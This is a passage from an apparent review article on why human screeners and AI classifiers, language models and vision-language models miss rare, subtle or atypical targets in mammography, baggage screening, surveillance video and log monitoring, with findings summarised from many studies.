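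Most of the false alarms come from trying to find the last few cancers. At a hundred to one, the Tokyo system's positive predictive value averaged about 0.53 across all levels of sensitivity, far higher than any system's at 90% sensitivity, so it could evidently find many of the cancers with few false alarms. The example images in the report support this, since every team detected the advanced lesions and most struggled with the faintest. An operator who raised the cut-off to get rid of false alarms would therefore miss mainly subtle lesions, though the purpose of surveillance is to catch disease early.

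The University of York's entry shows that high accuracy can be misleading. The team checked its model on a fifth of the training images, which it had set aside for this purpose. The model classified 97% of them correctly but found only 21 of the 32 images with neoplasia (66%), even though the team had oversampled the rare class during training. To find 90% of the neoplasia, the model had to flag every image that scored above 0.0078 on a scale from 0 to 1.

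Only two of the eleven teams, including the winner, explicitly recalibrated their scores afterwards. This should not have affected the winner's rank, because the organisers set each system's cut-off to give 90% sensitivity. Recalibration would matter in a clinic, where someone has to choose the cut-off before knowing which patients have cancer.

### Telling a language model how rare targets are

A general language or vision-language model used for screening often gives only a "yes" or "no", with no score on which to set a cut-off. Its criterion for answering "yes" then depends on its training and on everything in the prompt, including the instructions, any stated base rate, the examples and the other cases. When told that targets are rare, such a model could in principle require more evidence before answering "yes", as people do.

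Recent models can do the arithmetic. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) gave six model configurations word problems that stated a test's accuracy and a base rate of 1%, 10% or 30%. With a base rate of 1%, a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10%, the right answer is 8.3%, calculated as in the correction above. The configurations included GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and their direct answers were almost exactly right. Smaller models did worse when the numbers were part of a story. In a pilot with only four problems per condition, GPT-4o mini was off by an average of 11 percentage points and Qwen3-8B by 30.

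A screening model, however, has to weigh a base rate against its own reading of an image or text, rather than against a stated hit rate. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested this by having six open models of 4 to 12 billion parameters judge whether German texts came from a human or an AI. Each model did the task before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The prompt said that either 20% or 80% of the texts in the study were AI-written, while the texts stayed the same.

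As in the human experiments, it was mainly the criterion that changed. When the stated share rose, the criterion shifted towards answering "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, it could not shift because the model gave nearly every text the same answer. The average shift over all 72 was 1.19. Changes in d′ were small, averaging 0.14, and went in no consistent direction.

The size of the shift was often wrong. Going from 20% to 80% should add 2.77 to the log-odds of every text. The models added 6% to 51% of that before post-training, and five of the six added 1.3 to 3.9 times the correct amount afterward. The wording also affected the shift. For the post-trained Gemma 3 4B, naming the human share first cut the shift from 10.65 to 5.61, still twice the correct amount.

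Errors of this size would matter in screening. Consider again a case with a probability of 0.90 at even prior odds, and a prompt stating that 1% of cases contain a target. A model that gave the base rate its proper weight would put the probability at 8%. At half the proper weight it would be 47%, and at double the weight about 0.1%. Laubrock's results may not carry over directly to screening, because these small models could hardly tell AI texts from human ones, and some ranked them in the wrong order. Post-training also made their log-odds more extreme in general, which explains part of the apparent overuse of the base rate.

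Stating the base rate had less effect in an actual screening task. In *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026) had language models pick out relevant studies for five reviews of research literature. Telling the models how common relevant studies were made little difference, with no evidence that it improved their performance. Giving them studies in batches rather than one at a time changed their decisions more, by an amount that varied with how common relevant studies were. A model judging a batch can see the other cases, much as a human screener can remember earlier ones. This might let rarity itself influence the model's answers, though the comparison does not show that it did.

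### Instructions, defaults and examples

Instructions about how to behave also move the criterion. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) treated a chatbot's refusals as a screen, with unsafe requests as the targets. They gave 13 models the same requests under eight kinds of system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a user's message. All 13 refused more readily under prompts that stressed refusing (average criterion 0.30) than under prompts that stressed answering (0.55). With a d′ of about 2.4, which is typical of their results, the models would miss roughly 18% of unsafe requests under the refusing prompts and 26% under the answering ones. The kind of prompt had a much smaller and less consistent effect on d′.

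The 13 models included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These three were tested on only 28 to 30 requests each, compared with 850 for the open models, so there is little evidence on the strongest systems. More detailed instructions made models refuse more often without making them reliably better at recognising unsafe requests. Anyone whose rewritten prompt flags more targets should therefore check the false alarms before concluding that the screen has improved.

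A default answer stated in the prompt can have an even stronger effect. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025) tested vision-language models on medical images with a prompt that told them to depart from a given answer only if the image showed direct evidence against it. The models normally did better on typical anatomy than on unusual anatomy. Reversing the default raised accuracy on the unusual images and lowered it on the typical ones, so that the models did better on the unusual ones. This suggests that the models relied heavily on what the prompt led them to expect, and that a prompt describing nearly all cases as normal could make them miss the exceptions.

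Examples have much less effect. In *Criterion-Conditional In-Context Learning*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave vision-language models three labelled examples and asked them to classify a new image or video clip as normal or abnormal. The task had two versions, which differed only in whether an example with a minor irregularity was labelled "abnormal" or "normal". A model that picked up the intended standard should flag similar irregularities in the first version and clear them in the second.

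On surveillance video, GPT-4o got such borderline cases right under both standards 9% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 8%. Two random yes-or-no guesses would both be right 25% of the time. The models did worse because they tended to give the same answer whichever standard the examples implied. Gemini 2.5 Pro could do the basic task, since it was right 87% of the time on clips whose label was the same under both standards.

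Showing the models nine examples instead of three raised GPT-4o's score on industrial inspection from 30% to 59%, but did little for the open models. Training on pairs of conflicting standards worked better. It raised the score of one open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on surveillance video from 0% to 46% when the training used video, but only to 3% when it used medical scans. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro date from 2024 and 2025, and current models may adapt better.

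These results are less contradictory than they look, because the models had different tasks. An instruction to refuse more often, or a named default, requires only a general change in one direction, whereas a model given a single relabelled example must infer where a boundary now lies, which is harder. Training also seems to limit how much context can change a model's judgments. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), language models that rated content for safety mostly kept their verdicts when they received additional information. The verdicts changed more often on material whose words were rare in a large collection of training text. Verdicts may therefore be hardest to change where the models had the most relevant training data.

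A model's default strictness, or criterion, is also hard to measure. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) asked 16 language models whether to take an action such as using a tool, and most leaned towards "no". It then reversed the question, asking for instance whether using the tool would be a mistake. Four models' apparent caution was mainly a tendency to answer "No" to any question, while the other twelve were cautious under both wordings. A model's criterion on this test did not consistently predict its criterion on others, so a developer would have to measure it on the job the model will do.

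### Do language models overlook very rare events?

The human experiments vary how often a target actually appears in a long series. The closest attempt to do this with language models so far is Mao (2026), *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*. Three small open models (Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B) repeatedly called a software tool that failed at rates from one call in five to one in 10,000. Mao expected the models to explain a failure at greater length as failures became rarer, and then to stop treating it as noteworthy once failures became extremely rare.

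When the models had to explain every failure at once, their explanations were longest, averaging 28 words, at a failure rate of one call in twenty. At the three lowest failure rates, they averaged 17 to 19 words. However, the variation across failure rates was not statistically significant. The study measured how much the models wrote and how confident they said they were, but neither shows whether a model would have noticed a failure unprompted, so the study is not evidence for or against a prevalence effect.

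It does show how easily such an experiment can mislead. The original runs at the lowest failure rates had 50 calls each. At one failure in a thousand, a run of that length has a 95% chance (0.999^50) of containing no failures, and none of the 90 runs at the three lowest rates contained one. A graph of the results would have shown the models' response falling to zero, but only because there were no failures to respond to. Mao noticed this and planted one failure in each of 90 new runs, after a partly artificial history of successes.

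### Where a machine's strictness comes from

A fixed classifier has only one of the two thresholds in Wolfe and Van Wert's account of human search, the one for reporting a target. It has no threshold for ending a search, because it processes the whole image every time, even after a run of empty cases. Its reporting threshold changes only if someone moves it or, in effect, if someone corrects the scores for rarity without adjusting the threshold to match.

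However, the person who sets the threshold, like a human screener, hears far more about false alarms than about misses, and will therefore tend to raise it. The organisation would then show the same criterion shift as a human screener, even though the classifier has not changed. This shift is at least easier to trace in a machine than in a person. If the operators keep the scores, they can count how many cleared cases a lower threshold would have flagged, whereas a radiologist's report of "no abnormality" does not record how close the decision was.

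Language and vision-language models are closer to people, because telling them that targets are rare can shift their criterion without anyone changing a threshold. The shift varies with the model and the wording, and may be far too small or far too large. None of these studies gave a current model a long stream of images, varied how many contained a target, and counted the misses, as the basic human experiment does. Without that experiment, a good result on a balanced test is weak evidence of how many targets such a model will miss while checking a thousand harmless images in a single conversation.

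## Profusion: too many items, findings or alarms

Screeners can also miss targets because they have too much to examine. "Profusion" here covers four effects that researchers study under separate names. Clutter is an excess of items in one image, such as a tightly packed suitcase. When one case contains several targets, finding one makes people worse at finding the others. A long watch over many cases may wear down the person watching. In an alarm flood, alarms arrive faster than anyone can assess them. Machines don't get tired or bored, but they can also process only a limited amount at once.

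### Crowded images and crowded control rooms

Adding harmless items to a display makes people slower, less accurate or both. In *Attentional Control via Parallel Target-Templates in Dual-Target Search*, people looking for one target were right 90% of the time with four items on display and 78% with 16. When they were looking for either of two targets, they were right 81% of the time with four items and 67% with 16.

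Camera operators face an extreme version of this. *See no evil*, by Hodgetts, Vachon and colleagues, reviews studies of control rooms where one person monitored up to 50 screens or was responsible for as many as 175 cameras. In one experiment it describes, people detected less as the amount of visual information grew, whether it came from one scene or several. Removing screens may therefore help little if the remaining ones show busier places.

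Operators cope by choosing what to watch, based on recent crimes, rules of thumb and sometimes prejudice. Observers in control rooms have found them following young men in hooded sweatshirts on camera. An overloaded operator is therefore likely to miss mainly incidents involving people and places she considers harmless.

### Missing the second target

In the 1960s, radiologists noticed that a reader who has found one abnormality is more likely to miss another in the same image. They called this "satisfaction of search" because they thought the reader felt satisfied and stopped looking. Psychologists now prefer "subsequent search misses", which does not assume a cause. These misses make up as much as a third of some types of radiological reading error, according to Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), in *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*.

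In a laboratory experiment, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026, *Satisfaction of search*) measured how an obvious target affects people's ability to find a subtle one. They hid obvious and subtle semi-transparent faces in photographs of forests, to imitate the way a tumour blends into dense breast tissue. Each scene had three versions, with an obvious face, a subtle face or both, so the subtle face looked exactly the same whether or not an obvious one was present. Sixty members of the public found 58% of the subtle faces that appeared alone and 48% of those that appeared with an obvious face. For eighteen radiologists, the figures were 69% and 50%.

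Radiologists show a related effect on real X-rays. In *The influence of a vocalized checklist on detection of multiple abnormalities*, 20 radiologists read 64 chest X-rays twice, once with a simulated lung nodule added and once without. Half of the X-rays contained another abnormality. The added nodule made the radiologists much more reluctant to report the other abnormalities (a stricter criterion, in signal detection terms), even though a spoken checklist was directing their search.

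Researchers have proposed three main explanations. The original explanation is that people stop searching too early. According to the perceptual set theory, finding one target prepares people to see others like it and makes them more likely to miss targets that look different. According to the resource depletion theory, people use up attention and working memory on the target they have found, leaving less for the rest of the image.

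For a long time, most of the evidence was against early stopping. Radiologists in an early study spent as long on chest X-rays with two abnormalities as on those with one, yet missed more. But an unchanged total time can hide a less thorough search of part of the image. In a later study of chest CT scans, which consist of many image slices, readers spent 9 seconds longer on the slices that contained an added nodule and 12 seconds less on all the others, so their total time hardly changed.

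Hollingworth and colleagues avoided this problem by subtracting the time people spent reporting a face. Members of the public who missed a subtle face searched for an average of 16.5 seconds if it was the only face, but 12.8 seconds if they had already found an obvious one. People who searched longer after finding an obvious face found more of the subtle ones. This supports early stopping as one cause, but not the only one, because differences in search time accounted for only about a tenth of the variation between people in how much an obvious face hurt their performance (a correlation of −0.32). The task also had a time limit averaging 30 seconds a scene, which may have encouraged people to move on.

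Other experiments support the rival theories. Adamo and colleagues describe one in which removing a found target from the display reduced later misses, as the resource theory predicts. In a simulated baggage task with nearly a hundred kinds of target, people missed the second target less often when it resembled the first, as the perceptual set theory predicts. But they sometimes missed it even when the two were identical, so that theory can't explain all the misses either.

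*Satisfaction of Search in Multitrauma Patients*, by Berbaum, El-Khoury and Ohashi, found that readers missed more subtle fractures when the researchers added minor fractures to the case, but not when they added serious ones. The early-stopping theory therefore also needs some refinement, because if people stop once they have found something important enough, serious injuries should cause the most misses. A serious injury may make a reader more alert to others.

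These causes call for different remedies. A rule that makes readers keep searching after a first finding would help when they stop too early, which they also do when targets are rare or a machine has already marked something. If the found target is occupying the reader's memory, hiding it and showing the image again might work better. Neither remedy would help much when a reader sees the second abnormality and decides not to report it.

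### Long watches

People become worse at detecting targets during a long watch, a decline called the vigilance decrement. In the Second World War, radar operators began to miss aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes. The psychologist Norman Mackworth then had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two steps instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour, and the researchers recommended limiting such shifts to 30 minutes. Some airport and laboratory rules on breaks are based on this kind of research.

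Mammogram readers do not seem to suffer the same decline. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) studied 360 experts who read the mammograms of 1,069,566 women in England. The experts found a steady share of cancers over 200 cases in a row without a 20-minute break, which took most of them more than two hours. Over the same 200 cases, the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, and their average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55.

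The order of the cases does not explain this result, because in one arm of the trial two experts read the same batch in opposite orders and both recalled fewer women as they went on. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues explain the pattern by extending the two-threshold account of rare targets to time on task. On their account, as a session goes on, readers stop searching each image sooner and require more evidence before recalling a woman, while their d′ stays the same. They suggest that English readers recall so many women with minimal signs that they miss few cancers when they stop recalling the most doubtful cases. In a Norwegian study of 610,104 women, however, detected cancers fell by about 5% over the first 100 cases, while false alarms fell by 19%.

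The English result may not apply to camera operators, who cannot set their own pace as mammogram readers can. A theft on a live feed is over in seconds. In Näsholm, Rohlfing and Sauer (2014), *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?*, 84 soldiers with camera-monitoring experience and 87 civilians watched simulated security footage lasting either 2 or 43 minutes. Near the end, while they were describing a staged fight and drug deal, an unexpected person walked through the background for nine seconds. Two-thirds of the participants did not notice her. About half had watched the short clip, so even if everyone in the long-clip group missed her, nearly a third of the short-clip group must have missed her too. Fatigue therefore cannot fully explain the misses, because people can miss an unexpected event within two minutes if their attention is on something else.

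### Alarm floods

In July 1994, an explosion at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, followed hours of disturbances at the plant. According to the investigation by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, two operators faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, one every 2.4 seconds. If each alarm took 30 seconds to assess, two people working separately could have assessed 44 of them in that time.

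When a plant breaks down, most of the alarms may be true, because one fault sets off many others. This problem differs from the false alarms that a low base rate produces, and making each sensor more accurate would hardly help. Operators need a system that groups related alarms and puts the urgent ones first.

Guards at a quiet site face the same problem at a slower pace, with many nuisance alarms and perhaps one attack. *Characterizing Human Performance* (Speed, Wheeler and colleagues) describes an experiment in which people judge 1,000 alarms at a simulated facility, the last of which is always an attack. In the condition where attacks are rarest, it is the only one, so each participant must judge 999 nuisance alarms to provide one response to an attack. This helps explain why experiments on very rare targets are scarce.

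### Machines and cluttered displays

In *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, Wick (2026) gave AI models some classic tests of human visual search. In the main test, a model had to report whether a display contained a red T. In the easy version, the other letters were all black Ts, so colour alone was enough to identify the target. In the hard version, they were red Ls and black Ts, so the model had to combine colour and shape. Displays had 4, 8, 16 or 32 letters, and half contained the target. Wick compared the results with 75,910 human trials from an earlier study by Wolfe's group, which used bars instead of letters. In the hard version of that study, people looked for a red vertical bar among green vertical and red horizontal ones.

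Every model was perfect on the easy version. On the hard version with 32 letters, GPT-4o scored 50% and o4-mini 54%, which is no better than guessing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 90%, or 98% when it could reason before answering. The two frontier models in the study, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also scored 98%. People in the earlier study, who saw different displays, stayed at around 98% because they spent longer on bigger ones.

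The weaker models' errors were nearly all misses, with hardly any false alarms, so these models were not guessing at random. GPT-4o was right about half the time at that size, which means it answered "no" to almost every display and missed almost all of the 25 targets. People who give up on a difficult display also tend to answer "no". Newer models largely avoid this failure, at least for letters. A score of 98% means one error in 50 displays.

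Wick also compared the effort of people and models, measured by response time for people and by the number of reasoning tokens for models. Reasoning tokens are the words or parts of words that a model generates before it answers. The table shows how much each extra item added to these measures. The displays and units differed between people and models, so only the contrast between the last two columns can be compared across the two groups.

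| Task | Searcher | Added per item, target present | Added per item, no target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red vertical bar among green vertical and red horizontal bars | People | 9.2 milliseconds | 25.7 milliseconds |
| Red T among red Ls and black Ts | GPT-5.5 | 4.98 tokens | 2.94 tokens |
| Red T among red Ls and black Ts | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 tokens | 0.07 tokens |
| Black T among black Ls | GPT-5.5 | 3.8 tokens | 12.5 tokens |

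People work harder when there is no target, because they can stop as soon as they find one but have to check most of the display before deciding there isn't one. In the search for a red T, the models worked harder when the target was present. Wick suggests that they may not be checking the items one by one before answering "no". Alternatively, they may stop early when they find nothing and put their effort into confirming a target they have found.

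The reversal does not hold in general, though it would worry anyone who relies on a model to rule out targets. When all the letters were black, GPT-5.5 used many more tokens on displays without a target than on displays with one, much as people work harder when there is no target. Claude Opus 4.8 used only three or four tokens on each display without a target, however many letters there were, and was always right. The number of tokens evidently does not capture all the work a model does on an image.

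In a further test, for subsequent search misses, the models had to count one to four black Ts among black Ls in displays of up to 32 letters. Claude gave the exact number 96.7% of the time and GPT-5.5 99.3%. Neither had a significant tendency to undercount, and their errors did not grow as the number of targets rose. GPT-5.5 used more than a thousand reasoning tokens on the most crowded displays.

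This is good evidence that the models did not stop after the first T, but the test was easier than the human ones in two ways. All the targets looked alike, whereas people have most trouble when the second target is subtle or different from the first. The models were also asked how many targets there were, which requires searching on after finding one, whereas a searcher asked whether anything is wrong can stop there. Wick collected no human data on the counting task, so the claim that people would have done worse is a prediction.

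The models' errors also include false alarms. When asked whether displays of only vertical bars contained a tilted one, Claude wrongly said yes in 49 of 100 cases. People find this task easy because a tilted bar stands out at once. GPT-5.5 made no errors but used more than three times as many tokens as on the reverse task.

The study has one author, uses synthetic letters and bars, and has only 25 trials for each combination of conditions. A model with a true error rate of about 11%, which would be serious in a weapons screen, could still answer all 25 correctly. Each display was a separate request, so the study did not test how a model performs over a long series of images in one conversation.

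### Long videos

A machine is most likely to be overloaded when it receives hours of video or thousands of pages at once. Seo and Kim (2026) tested this in *Natural-Language Temporal Grounding in Hour-Long Videos is a Search Problem*, using 2,273 questions about when something happens in a video. The events typically lasted 9 seconds, and the videos averaged 76 minutes. Seo and Kim scored each answer by how much the model's interval overlapped the true one, with 1 as a perfect match.

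Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, averaged 0.58 on an older set of short clips but 0.11 on the long videos. Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 0.47 to 0.12, and GPT-5.4 from 0.30 to 0.01. When the researchers cut the long videos to 30 seconds around the event, Qwen's score rose back to 0.57, so it could recognise the events. In 85 of 100 bad failures they examined, Qwen had chosen the wrong part of the video.

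A model can miss an event because it never receives the frames that show it. GPT-5.4 got 64 frames per video, or about one every 71 seconds, so a 9-second event would usually fall between two frames. *Factorized Context Attention* (2026) reports a similar effect in a small model that samples 144 frames from a video of any length. The model's accuracy at answering questions about a single planted image fell by about 17 points as the video grew from 144 frames to 2,025. An operator may believe that such a system has processed the whole recording when it has skipped most of it.

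A model can also miss an event that appears in the frames it receives. Qwen's best score was only 0.11, with 2,048 frames, or about one every two seconds. At that rate, it must have received several frames of a typical event. A much simpler program, which compares each frame with the wording of the question, scored 0.27. Qwen's score rose to 0.35 when it was given only about six minutes of video chosen by that program.

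Searching first and examining afterwards is thus a promising remedy, but it requires a description of the target. Every question in this test was about an event that occurred, whereas a security system must also recognise when nothing has happened. The videos were mainly films, documentaries and similar material, not surveillance footage.

Rarity within a video also makes objects harder to find. In *LongEgoRefer* (2026), models had to locate objects in first-person recordings of up to two hours. All of them did much worse on objects that appeared only briefly or occasionally, and performance also dropped for events in the middle or late parts of a recording. These drops resemble a prevalence effect or a vigilance decrement, but they more likely come from how a model samples and weighs a long input, because a model that receives the whole recording at once does not process it over two hours.

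*The Low-Frequency Trap* (2026) tested the closest machine counterpart to an alarm flood by asking models to count simple events in 2,190 artificial videos. Gemini 3.6 Flash could reliably count up to 12 lasting changes when they came no faster than one a second. When many events came in quick succession, it found only 18% of them, and 0.2% of its totals were correct. This contrasts with the near-perfect counting of letters in a still image.

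Current systems can search far longer recordings, but with modest success. *Searching Ultra-Long Videos with Decision Models* (2026) compares two methods that use GPT-6 Luna to answer questions about videos averaging 24, 52 and 106 hours. Their accuracy ranged from 24% to 42%. Both did worst on the shortest videos, so question difficulty evidently matters as well as length.

### Long documents and logs

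In text, length alone may do less harm than it seems to. A language model divides a fixed amount of attention among all the tokens in its input, according to how relevant each one appears. The share that goes to the evidence is

share = e^(s*) / (e^(s*) + sum of e^(s) over all other tokens)

where s* is the relevance score of the evidence and s is the score of another token. Suppose that the evidence has a weight, e^(s*), of 100. A thousand irrelevant tokens with a weight of 0.01 each add only 10 to the total, and the evidence keeps 91% of the attention. Ten close rivals with a weight of 50 each would leave it with 17%.

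Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested whether five small open models could find a code in a text containing a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821". With up to 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, one model was still right at least 96% of the time. When the filler consisted of similar sentences about secret codes, its accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%.

Most of the loss came from texts in which another sentence gave the river a different code, so it is less like the effect of clutter on people than it seems. Nothing marked either code as the right one, so a wrong answer does not mean that the model overlooked the evidence. In short texts without such a contradiction, accuracy was 97% to 100% despite the similar sentences. All the longer texts with similar sentences contained contradictions, so the experiment can't show whether thousands of similar sentences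 without contradictions would make the model miss a target.

In tasks closer to screening, models do perform worse on long documents. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) tested how well models find errors in financial documents. Their F1 score was nearly 60% on short industry reports but under 10% on bond prospectuses, their lowest score for any document type. The documents also differ in content, and the score for regulations was 50%, so length is probably only part of the reason.

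*Gavel* (2026) compared summaries of legal cases with checklists of what they should contain. As the case files grew from 32,000 to 512,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from including 64% of the required items to including 48%. The proportion of its included content that was correct rose slightly, from 63% to 68%. Its summaries grew from 405 to 560 words, while those written by people grew from 470 to 1,339. The model seems to have stopped writing too soon for the amount of material. This resembles early stopping in people, although summarizing is a different task from screening.

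Long inputs can also produce false alarms. Across 26 models in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), accuracy fell by a median of 10 percentage points as inputs grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Much of the decline came from models inventing answers about things not in the documents.

The kind of task also matters. In *LEAPS* (2026), as inputs grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, models stayed fairly steady at recalling a stated fact but got worse at tracking something that changes. Recalling one planted sentence is therefore a poor test for a model that has to monitor a computer network. *LogCDM* (2026) points out that some anomalies in computer logs contain no unusual event, only an unusual order of events across a whole session. A detector that reads a limited number of messages at a time may never see enough of the sequence to find them. *ContraLog* (2026)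 acknowledges that its detector cannot find an anomaly spread over more messages than it can read at once.

One remedy is to keep the input short. *You don't need long context* (2026) reports that frontier models lose little or no accuracy on a broad range of long tasks if they frequently condense what they have read. In screening, condensing carries a risk that ordinary tasks may not reveal. A model that condenses a day of logs has to choose what to keep before later events are logged, so it could discard a minor login error that turns out to be the first step of an attack.

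### Drift instead of fatigue

Unlike a fixed classifier, a language model that works through many cases in one conversation may change its answers as the conversation grows, even though the model itself stays the same. In the experiment with rare tool failures, Mao found that Llama 3.1 8B sometimes reported declining confidence as the trials accumulated, without being asked to. The two other models did not, and lower stated confidence does not necessarily mean worse detection.

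Over months, the cases change as a camera lens gets dirty, a hospital buys a new scanner, or a software update alters the format of a log. This input drift has some of the same effects as fatigue, but rest does not cure it, and it affects every case that passes through the system. In the London mammography trial, for example, a threshold based on older data flagged far more women than the team wanted, though too many alarms are at least easy to notice.

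Drift in the other direction is harder to detect. If a dirty lens lowers the evidence from every case by half a standard deviation, a screen with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% will miss 22% of targets instead of 10%, assuming bell curves of equal width and an unchanged threshold. False alarms will fall from 5% of harmless cases to 1.6%. The staff would see two-thirds fewer false alarms and could easily conclude that the system had improved.

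## Atypical targets: rare kinds and unusual appearances

A screen with a low overall miss rate can still miss most targets of one kind. Sometimes the kind is rare, like a gas can in hand luggage, which seldom turns up but looks like any other gas can. In other cases the kind is common but the individual target looks unusual. Screeners often find knives, but a knife lying edge-on to the X-ray beam shows up as little more than a thin line. The two problems need different remedies, because extra practice or extra training examples can make a rare kind familiar but cannot add detail to a faint image.

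### Kinds that almost never appear

The best-known evidence on very rare kinds comes from Airport Scanner, a phone game whose players check simulated X-rays of carry-on bags for 78 kinds of prohibited item. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) analysed data from millions of these searches. Thirty of the kinds each appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players found only 27% of these items, according to APS's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. They found 92% of the items whose kinds appeared more than 1% of the time.

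Detection closely followed the logarithm of an item's frequency (adjusted R² of 0.92), so each halving of frequency lowered players' detection rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

Prevalence figures for a whole category can be misleading because specific targets within it may be much rarer. Cancer is present in about 0.5% of mammograms (50 in 10,000), but Mitroff and Biggs point out that architectural distortion, one possible sign of cancer, appears in fewer than 0.05% (five in 10,000).

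Mitroff and Biggs tested no professional screeners, as Smithsonian Magazine's *It's Relatively Easy to Spot Water Bottles in Airport Scanners* points out, and players of the game face no real consequences for missing a stick of dynamite. Unfamiliarity with the items probably doesn't explain the misses, because the analysis covered only "elite" players who had already seen all 78 kinds, according to iHLS's *Rare Prohibited Items Harder to Detect by Airport Screening*. A more serious problem is that the kinds differed in appearance as well as frequency. If the rarest items were also the hardest to see, rarity doesn't account for all of the gap between 27% and 92%.

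### Typicality at equal frequency

To separate the two, an experimenter has to make the same item common for some people and rare for others. In *The influence of category representativeness on the low prevalence effect*, O'Donnell and Wyble (2022) first asked 44 students to list items banned from carry-on bags. The students mentioned knives 23 times and never mentioned gas cans. Fifty other students then searched for prohibited items in displays of four objects, with two seconds per display. Half the displays contained a target. For some students, 90% of the targets were knives and 10% were gas cans, and for the others the proportions were reversed. A second experiment used water bottles, which 12 students had listed, and fireworks, which two had listed.

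| Target | Found when frequent (45% of displays) | Found when rare (5% of displays) |
|---|---|---|
| Knife | 94.7% | 83.8% |
| Gas can | 87.8% | 44.8% |
| Water bottle | 90.6% | 70.8% |
| Firework | 91.9% | 59.6% |

Items in the same column were equally frequent, so differences within a column come from the items themselves. Students missed 16% of rare knives but 55% of rare gas cans. A uniformly stricter criterion cannot explain this gap. Assuming bell curves of equal width, the shift that lowered the share of knives found from 95% to 84% would have lowered the share of gas cans from 88% to about 70%, but students found only 45%. Students found water bottles and fireworks equally often when both were frequent, but found fewer fireworks than water bottles when both were rare.

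O'Donnell and Wyble explain the pattern by the priority a searcher gives to each kind of item. The searcher first gives the highest priority to items that readily come to mind. Finding an item raises the priority of its kind, while the priority of every other kind decays a little. Each find also reminds the searcher of the whole category, which raises the priority of its most typical members most. A knife therefore keeps some priority during a long run of gas cans, but a gas can loses nearly all its priority during a long run of knives.

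The displays were much simpler than X-rays of packed bags, and a prevalence of 5% is far higher than that of the rarest items in the phone game. The experiment also defined typicality by what people think of, which is not quite the same as what things look like.

*Categorical templates are more useful when features are consistent* (Hout, Robbins and colleagues, 2017) deals with appearance more directly. It gives the example of someone searching for a relative's mobile phone who expects a flat rectangle and so could look straight at an old flip phone without recognising it. In the experiment, students searched for six kinds of vehicle that served as targets equally often. They took 2.5 seconds to find ambulances, school buses and police cars, which have a consistent appearance, and 3.4 seconds to find sedans, SUVs and delivery trucks, which vary more. In greyscale, the gap shrank to about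 a third of a second and was no longer statistically significant, though each version of the experiment had only seven or eight participants.

Typicality affects both where people look and what they recognise. *Effects of target typicality on categorical search* (Maxfield, Stalder and Zelinsky, 2014) used pictures that people had rated for how typical they were of their category. Searchers looked at more typical targets sooner and, once looking at them, confirmed them faster. The researchers also trained a simple classifier on the same categories, and its confidence fell as typicality fell. The study measured speed and confidence rather than misses, but a system that applies a confidence cut-off will miss targets that score below it.

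Familiar objects are also easier to miss in unexpected places. *Object-Scene Relationships Vary the Magnitude of Target Prevalence Effects in Visual Search* reports that rarity hurts detection more when a target is somewhere unusual in a scene, because people spend more time looking where such objects normally are.

Zsido, Hout and colleagues (2024) tested whether dangerous targets stand out even when they are rare. In *No evidence of attentional prioritization for threatening targets in visual search*, people searched among 32 objects for snakes or rabbits. Across two experiments with 224 people, rarity increased misses as usual, and searchers were slower and less accurate with snakes than with harmless animals.

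### How an average hides a small group

Machines miss uncommon kinds of target for a different reason from human experts. Training minimises average error, so each kind counts in proportion to its number of examples. Suppose that 960 of 1,000 targets are of the ordinary type and 40 are of an unusual subtype, and that training could produce either of two classifiers. Classifier A finds 938 of the ordinary targets and 12 of the unusual ones, for a total of 950. Classifier B finds 908 and 36, for a total of 944. If both raise the same number of false alarms, training will favour classifier A, even though its sensitivity is 95% overall and only 30% for the subtype.

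Fixing the problem would improve the developers' reported results only slightly. If version A found all 40, its overall sensitivity would rise from 95% to 97.8%.

An ordinary test may not reveal the weakness either. A test set with 200 targets would contain about eight of the subtype, and a screen with a long-run detection rate of 30% for that subtype has almost a one-in-five chance of finding at least half of them. In security work, adversaries can choose to be atypical, so the mix of targets in a test set may not reflect the mix a screen will encounter in use.

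Developers can give a rare subtype more weight in training or set a minimum sensitivity for each subtype. Both steps require someone to have noticed and labelled the subtype.

### Breast cancers that AI misses

RSNA's *How Well Does AI Detect Invasive Breast Cancers?* describes a study in the journal *Radiology* of which tumours one commercial AI system missed. Sung Eun Song and colleagues in Seoul ran the software on the mammograms of 1,082 women diagnosed with 1,097 invasive cancers between 2014 and 2020. It failed to mark the right place for 154 of the cancers (14%), which the researchers counted as missed.

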